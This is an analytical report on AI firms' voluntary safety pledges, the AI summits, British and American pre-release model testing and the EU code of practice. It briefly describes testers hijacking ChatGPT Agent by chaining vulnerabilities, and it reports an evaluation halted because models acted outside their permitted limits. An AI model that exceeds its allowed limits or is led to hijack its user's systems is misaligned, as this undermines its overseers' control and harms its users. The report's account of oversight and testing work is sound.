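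By August 2025 Anthropic was again listing the 2023 commitments, fourth among eight sets of pledges. It tagged each section of the page with the related pledges, but none of the tags named the 2023 commitments. The same was true in July 2026, when the tags named pledges made in Seoul and elsewhere. Anthropic still described red-teaming, testing by government bodies, rewards for finding vulnerabilities and published reports on new models, all of which the 2023 text had asked for. The firm had therefore continued much of the promised work after it stopped reporting that work against the 2023 commitments. It may have done so because the newer pledges overlapped with the old ones, or because it had its own reasons to do the work.

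In February 2025 OpenAI released an update on its commitments, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI issued or revised safety frameworks, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. These frameworks were based more on the promises firms made at the 2024 Seoul summit than on the White House list. They contain more detail about dangerous capabilities, but a firm can rewrite its own framework much more easily than a text it agreed with a government.

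*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks, documents what this freedom allows. Anthropic's early policy committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A later version promises delay as needed, but only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic announced a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments", but it left some dropped promises unmentioned, including one about deleting model weights. The condition about a lead fits the bargaining model, in which competition makes a promise harder to keep. It also means that a rival's progress could end the promise even if the danger from Anthropic's own models had not changed.

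*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier firms, including those of 2023, as the weakest institutional design in its sample. It objects mainly that the firms themselves define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. This criticism concerns the design of the commitments and doesn't show that any firm broke one.

Some evidence suggests that firms pay more attention to legal duties than to voluntary commitments. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined four companies' documents and found that they covered mandated subjects more than voluntary ones such as accountability and explainability. What firms write about is weak evidence of what they do, but Anthropic's documents show a similar division. In December 2025 it published a separate framework to comply with California's new AI law and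 other regulations, and kept its older policy as a voluntary document. If California's law covers "substantially the same issues" as the 2023 commitments, some of those commitments may have expired under their own terms, but no one is responsible for deciding whether they have.

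## Pledges made at international summits, 2023 to 2026

GO-Science's claim implies that AI firms cooperate more when states agree with each other. The international AI summits are a good place to look for this effect, because states and firms have often signed pledges there within days of each other. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In November 2026, France gathered a smaller group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

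### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on managing the risks of AI together. Several firms published their safety policies beforehand at the British government's request, but the declaration was an agreement among states.

In Seoul, firms signed a document of their own. The British government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names 16 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments:

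- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics;
- from the United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute;
- from Canada, France and China respectively: Cohere, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai.

Each firm promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. In it, the firm had to explain how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, which severe risks it would treat as intolerable, and how it would keep its models below those limits. If it could not, the firm promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The firms also promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life and to keep investing in their ability to test for them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety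 commitments*.

Each firm decides when its promise to stop applies. It sets its own limits, with input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". No outsider gained the power to delay a release, so the commitments reach only step 2 on the scale of cooperation, published information. They improved on the White House list of 2023 in one respect, because a dated promise to publish a document is easy to check.

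Zhipu signed the companies' pledge at Seoul, but China joined neither of the two texts agreed by governments. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* reproduces. A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. China was not among them, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

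### Who published a safety framework

By March 2025, soon after the deadline, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ten were original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments later. Six other original signatories had not published a framework: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

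Ten out of sixteen is a fair result for a promise with no penalty, but not all ten can be credited to the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its first a few days before the summit. The other seven firms acted after signing, though xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it replaced in August 2025.

The documents also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores, which measure only what firms wrote, ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%.

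The timing of the frameworks is their most interesting feature for GO-Science's claim, because four American firms became more open just as their government was pulling back from agreements on AI. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their frameworks in February 2025. By then President Trump had repealed the executive order that required firms to report test results, and the United States was about to refuse to sign the states' declaration in Paris.

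The states may still deserve some of the credit, because they set the deadline when relations were better. A firm that missed it would have had to explain an obvious gap in Paris. Firms also expected to face duties under European law. Whatever their reasons, once firms had made the promise, they could keep it without continued agreement among states.

### The Paris and New Delhi summits

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and moved the emphasis from safety towards investment, inclusion and the environment. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

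The United States and Britain gave different reasons for not signing the statement at the 2025 Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The summit produced no successor to the Seoul commitments.

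A year later in New Delhi, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and more than 80 other countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit. The declaration was voluntary and general, which probably made it easy to sign. Several leading developers separately pledged to share aggregated information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both measures are useful, especially to countries whose languages AI handles badly, but neither lets a government examine a model before its release.

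The broadest agreement among states since Bletchley thus came with a weaker promise from firms than the one made in Seoul. Wide agreement may even make strict terms harder to reach, since each additional signatory can object to them.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six countries signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten firms that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

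The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) described the statement as open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of endorsers but left out Sakana AI without explanation. By 23 November, Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

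The text commits governments, researchers and developers to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. All signatories accept responsibility according to their role, including "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will also share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts.

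Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent testers, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a firm could argue that the outside testing it already allows is enough or, if it allows none, that access isn't appropriate yet.

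The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points to the absence of shared risk limits. The Call also sets no deadlines. In this respect it requires less of firms than the Seoul commitments, under which every signatory had to define intolerable risks and publish its framework by a known date. Its clauses on shutdown and incident alerts go further than Seoul's, at least on paper. On the scale of depth, the Call is a promise that could lead to access for outside testers.

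Firms also stood to gain. The text calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework and says that governments should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. A firm that expects regulation somewhere might accept mild promises in return for a say in the rules.

### Where firms and their governments parted

The table sets the states' signatures beside the firms' pledges.

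| Meeting | States that signed | Firms' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None in the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | 16 firms, including Zhipu: publish a safety framework |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or UK | No new joint safety pledge |
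| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US, UK and China | Share usage data and test in more languages |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six, without the US or China | Ten firms: disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, some outside evaluation |

On the day of the Paris Call, Cohere (Canada) and Mistral (France) were the only two of the ten firms whose home governments had also signed. Britain, where Synthesia is based, signed a day later. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the United States, where they are based, had not. Along with Zhipu's signature in Seoul, this shows that a firm can make an international pledge that its own government has not joined.

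The evidence is mixed. Nine American firms signed the Seoul commitments, when the US government was also signing, but only three of them (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the Paris Call on the first day. Google and Meta may have stayed away partly because the US government did, which would fit the idea that firms follow states. They may equally have disliked the terms. For example, the Paris Call describes the removal of safeguards from models as a risk to be addressed, which matters most to firms that release model weights for anyone to download. American firms had also been offered a domestic pledge, the White House accord, six weeks earlier in September. Signatures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

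Still, the claim holds only if firms respond to agreement among states, and a firm deals mainly with the governments that can regulate it or buy from it. OpenAI sells in France whether or not the United States signs a French declaration, so it has a reason to sign in Paris even when American diplomats don't.

### The call for a global framework

Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing something much broader, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He was closing an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that the UN had organised with Barbados. The proposal covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to apply these measures, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai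 Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust because governments held the makers to account. None of this binds a firm yet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor would have to complete most of the year's work.

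Interest among states has grown. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). However, raising a concern in a speech does not commit a state to act. Guterres also said that the ability to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. A framework could win the support of almost every UN member and still do little if the United States or China refused to apply it to its own firms.

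Some speakers at Bridgetown proposed ways to pressure the firms directly. allAfrica reports that Macron wanted to make market access conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the sale of a frontier model should be conditional on her government being able to cut it off in an emergency. A small country can't do much with such a condition alone, because a firm can afford to lose it as a customer. If many countries adopted the same condition, a firm would lose more sales by refusing, which would raise the cost of refusal in the bargaining model.

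### Does agreement on climate carry over to AI?

GO-Science argues that the Paris Agreement on climate helps cooperation on AI, and bases this argument on the institutions that states founded after the Second World War. The argument is most plausible if each working institution gave states more trust in each other, more practice at negotiating and more to lose from a quarrel.

The post-war institutions may have appeared together because they had the same causes. The United States was by far the strongest economy, and its government wanted all of them. The winners of the war also feared repeating the 1930s. Under those conditions, states might have agreed on trade even if the United Nations had never existed.

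The Baruch Plan may be the post-war failure of cooperation most relevant to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan. Both countries had helped found the United Nations a year earlier, yet they did not trust each other enough to share control of a powerful new technology. In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the post-war institutions, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for this.

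Recent events test the argument more directly. Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Between those dates, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. On their own, these events seem to show a retreat on climate carrying over to AI.

A change of government explains the American case better. Trump ordered the climate withdrawal and repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the same day. The new administration distrusted international commitments and regulation in both fields, so it could have rejected the AI statement without leaving the climate agreement first.

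That explanation doesn't work for Britain. Its government also changed, in July 2024, but the new Labour government wanted more action on climate and still declined to sign in Paris. By 10 November 2026, Britain had joined the Paris Call. It belonged to the climate agreement throughout, so its membership cannot explain the change in its position.

China was also a member of the climate agreement throughout. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but did not sign the Seoul texts or the Paris Call. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration within weeks of formally leaving the climate agreement. Membership is a crude measure of climate cooperation. GO-Science notes that China, Russia, Australia and Brazil sent no head of state to the 2022 climate conference but remained committed to the agreement. A finer measure might show some connection between climate cooperation and AI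 pledges, although five meetings are too few to establish one.

Scholars of international relations have studied a more deliberate version of the idea, called issue linkage, in which states negotiate two subjects together. Suppose that state A would gain 5 from an AI agreement and state B would lose 2, while a climate agreement would do the reverse. Each state would refuse the agreement that leaves it worse off, but both would gain 3 if they accepted the two as a package.

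There is evidence that such packages can work. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Paul Poast compared successful and failed negotiations over military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. In a well-known case from climate diplomacy, the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization in 2004, and Russia then ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

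Linkage can also prevent an agreement, as James Sebenius explained in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), a study of what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. If a new government in state A values the climate agreement at −6, the package is worth −1 to A, and both agreements fail. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in Paris in 2025. The statement covered sustainability as well as AI governance, and the American government had just turned against climate commitments. Vance's speech concentrated on regulation, so the environmental wording was probably not decisive, but it can't have made the text more attractive to Washington.

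Research on linkage offers little support for the idea that cooperation on climate generally spills over to AI. In Poast's cases and in the Russian one, one side offered the other something specific. No state at the AI summits is known to have offered a climate concession in return for a promise on AI, or the reverse. Ernst Haas, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), distinguished links that states make for bargaining advantage from links that rest on a shared understanding of how two problems are connected. AI and climate are connected in the second way, through the electricity that data centres use. But a government could agree to limit that electricity use without learning anything about what a model can do.

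Macron's proposal on market access is much closer to the kind of linkage that has worked. It would tie AI safety to trade, and the offer would go to the firms themselves.

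## Government testing of AI models before release

Governments and AI firms work together on oversight mainly through pre-deployment evaluation, in which someone outside the firm tests a model before its release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) leads this work in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does so in the United States. Neither body can require a firm to submit a model for testing, but the arrangement has continued through a change of government in both countries.

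### The first agreements

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, firms including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to a voluntary scheme that let government institutes test new models before release. The scheme was separate from the states' declaration. The British and American institutes, both then called the AI Safety Institute, later agreed to align their methods, exchange staff and information, and run joint tests, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*. MeriTalk reported that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024.

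The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each agreement provided for the institute to get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the firms. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

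Both firms faced some regulatory threat when they made the agreements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. Sam Altman wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Magazine. A firm that feared separate rules in every state would have good reason to want this, but Altman's only stated reason was that the United States should keep its lead.

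Britain has published some of its later agreements. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the British technology department and OpenAI say they may set up a new programme to share technical information with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) lasts 36 months and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the firm's frontier models. Neither document is legally binding or specifies how long before release AISI should receive a model.

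### How a test works

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI described its work with the two institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and Anthropic described its own in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The firm first gives testers material that its customers never see. A finished model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, so testers also need versions with some or all of the protections removed. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on how its safeguards worked and which weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse and prototypes of its safeguards, and let AISI read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger.

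The testers then measure what the model can do and try to get past its protections. CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and develops its methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name. AISI worked with OpenAI mostly on safeguards against biological misuse. Its research with Google DeepMind is broader and includes AI's effects on the economy, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

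CAISI's evaluations are unclassified. Since June 2026, the United States has also had a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has the deciding role in that process.

Testers report their findings to the firm, which changes its safeguards and lets the testers try again. AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week between May and August 2025, while OpenAI was preparing and releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in its products, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the software that detects misuse. Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of one safeguard after a government team defeated it, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

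CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, is the clearest example of a flaw being found and fixed. In July 2025 CAISI discovered two security vulnerabilities. Its team first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them, but when the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

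Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand the design, but the team attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. The example is good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws that a firm has missed, though it is weaker evidence for testing before release, since users were exposed to the flaw until CAISI found it.

The public learns much less than the firm does. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and GLM-5.2. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 for anyone to download, so CAISI could study it without Z.ai's cooperation. By August 2026 Congress was asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

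### What each side gains

A government with access to an unreleased model can learn about a danger before criminals or foreign states can exploit it. Its staff also gain practical experience they could not get from a firm's published documents. The AI Security Institute writes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

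Testing gives firms access to specialists they would struggle to hire. Anthropic says governments have particular expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). Firms may also benefit commercially, since OpenAI lists increased adoption among the results of the collaboration. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may have done so because it values the tests, or because it wants a friendly tester strong enough to make a regulator seem unnecessary.

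The British memoranda cover business interests as well as testing. OpenAI's covers the use of AI in government and possible sites for data centres. Google DeepMind's mentions a version of its Gemini model for government departments, but rules out any advantage in competition for contracts. In the bargaining model's terms, Britain has not offered a contract in return for access, though a firm might still hope for goodwill.

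Most public information about these benefits comes from the firms and the testers, and both have reasons to present the partnership as a success. Neither firm's account describes a flaw it declined to fix or a release it postponed because of a test.

### Mythos and the expansion of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, they allow joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI had already renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated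 memoranda.

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its ability to hack. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a White House "scrambling" to understand the model and decide what to do about it. In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss security concerns about Mythos and similar models. Officials were also looking for ways around a ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products, so that the agencies could use Mythos.

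One of Axios' sources said that a framework for testing models used by governments was already being planned before Mythos appeared. That framework would have put the Pentagon in charge and was separate from CAISI's agreements. CAISI, too, already had two years of agreements to build on, which it had renegotiated partly to fit the 2025 Action Plan. Mythos therefore probably gave the expansion urgency and political support, but the timing alone doesn't prove that CAISI needed it to sign the three firms.

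### The executive order on pre-release review

In early May 2026, the White House was also considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), one option was a formal government review. Some officials preferred a system in which the government would see each model first but could not block its release.

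President Trump planned to sign a draft executive order on AI on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes this to concerns that the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised objections. Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

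The signed text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adopts the option of access without a veto. It sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified way to measure how well a model can hack, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
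3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

Every step in Trump's order is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Biden's 2023 order required firms to report the results of their own tests. Trump's order allows for deeper cooperation by giving officials access to the model itself, but only if the firm agrees.

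The agencies finished the details by 3 August, about 60 days after the signing, as the order required. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The disclosures came too late to have caused the order, but they must have made the tests look more necessary. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting on 4 August to review the framework. The White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies (Fortune, 2026).

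The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since these centres don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would help outsiders judge the process, but firms could still choose not to take part.

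### A small tester without a veto

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It must use this to hire specialists and buy computing power, competing for both with some of the richest companies in the world. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days as director in April 2026, reportedly under pressure. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

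CAISI cannot stop a release, whatever its tests show, but the White House has restricted models by other means. In June 2026, the same month as the order that disclaimed any requirement for government approval before release, a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The suspension and the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggest that a firm may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test when the same government can make its next launch difficult. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that a later programme, Gold Eagle, turned the request for early access into something close to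 a condition of release.

Testing can also create dangers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AISI stopped an evaluation in July 2026 because models from OpenAI and another developer acted outside its permitted limits.

### When Washington asked firms to hold back from Britain

Firms can stop cooperating with a tester at any time. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had reviewed them. Its explanation was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The firms did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Politico reporting relayed in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

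Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. If the first refusal came before the White House's request, Anthropic was already exercising its freedom to refuse.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and would let firms share models with Britain's AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer line on international safety work. The interruption was short, but it shows how much British oversight of American models depends on the US government.

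Relations between governments mattered in this case, as GO-Science's claim implies, but none of the three factors in that claim was the stated reason. The firms sided with the government that had more power over them, as the bargaining model would predict.

### Why the partnership survived

Many observers expected the American institute to abandon safety work when Trump returned to office. The new administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, and in 2026 renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's Labour government similarly renamed the AI Safety Institute, which it had inherited from the Conservatives, the AI Security Institute in 2025.

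The new names required little change to the tests. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that its partnership with the American institute had covered hacking, chemical and biological dangers for more than a year. A government that distrusted talk of AI safety could still regard these dangers as matters of national security. The agreements did not depend on Biden's executive order, so they stayed in force after Trump repealed it.

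The institute also became useful for competing with China. Its duties include assessing the AI systems of American adversaries for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An administration that wanted to win a technological race could therefore justify funding the institute, even before Mythos made the dangers of American models harder to ignore.

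The threat of regulation explains the firms' participation less well. It may have helped bring OpenAI and Anthropic into the first agreements, but both firms stayed even though the threat of federal rules fell after January 2025. They still gained free expert testing and a better relationship with a government that can buy or restrict their products.

Firms' agreements to give the government access to their models have held up better than public access to the test results. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Under a mandate, firms could no longer withdraw from testing, but outsiders would still need CAISI to publish its findings before they could judge the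 quality of the tests.

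## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

AI firms have less choice about oversight in the European Union than in Britain or the United States, where they can still decline to let officials examine a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, including companies based elsewhere. A firm can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how it meets those duties. Most of the largest American developers signed the code in 2025, but xAI signed only one of its three chapters and Meta refused to sign.

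### The duties in the Act

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of such a model must document certain information for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

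Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its risks. These include help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these firms.

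The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Firms have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a firm to reduce a risk. It can also fine a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For a company with Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the limit would be roughly $5 billion.

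In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to this power in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The power comes close to step 4 on the scale of depth, though a firm doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

### Drafting the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The parties included model developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts issued three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version followed on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect.

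The transparency chapter includes a form for recording the information that the Act requires, and the copyright chapter covers the policy that every provider needs. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few firms whose models carry systemic risk, and is by far the most demanding. A firm that follows it writes a framework for managing risks and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. With some exceptions, the firm also has outside evaluators examine the model, which is step 3 on the scale.

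This chapter affects how a firm organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment that requires the firm to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is adequate. Those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

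Firms and rights groups tried to change the text. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that firms had to assess, but the third moved it to an optional list. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the process in protest, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected. The final code partly reversed this change. Firms must consider fundamental rights when they look for possible risks, but only four risks always require a full analysis: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

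Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. That may help explain the narrower list, but the drafters also had a legal argument for it. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate.

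Neither rights holders nor AI companies got all they wanted. A coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' organisations said in July 2025 that the code and its accompanying measures failed to protect their members' work. The Commission refused a request from some European AI companies, including Mistral, to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

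### Who signed, and why

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than firms get if they prove their compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that considers how to apply the code consistently. When it invited firms to sign, the Commission said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the code. Under the AI Act, it must consider a firm's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

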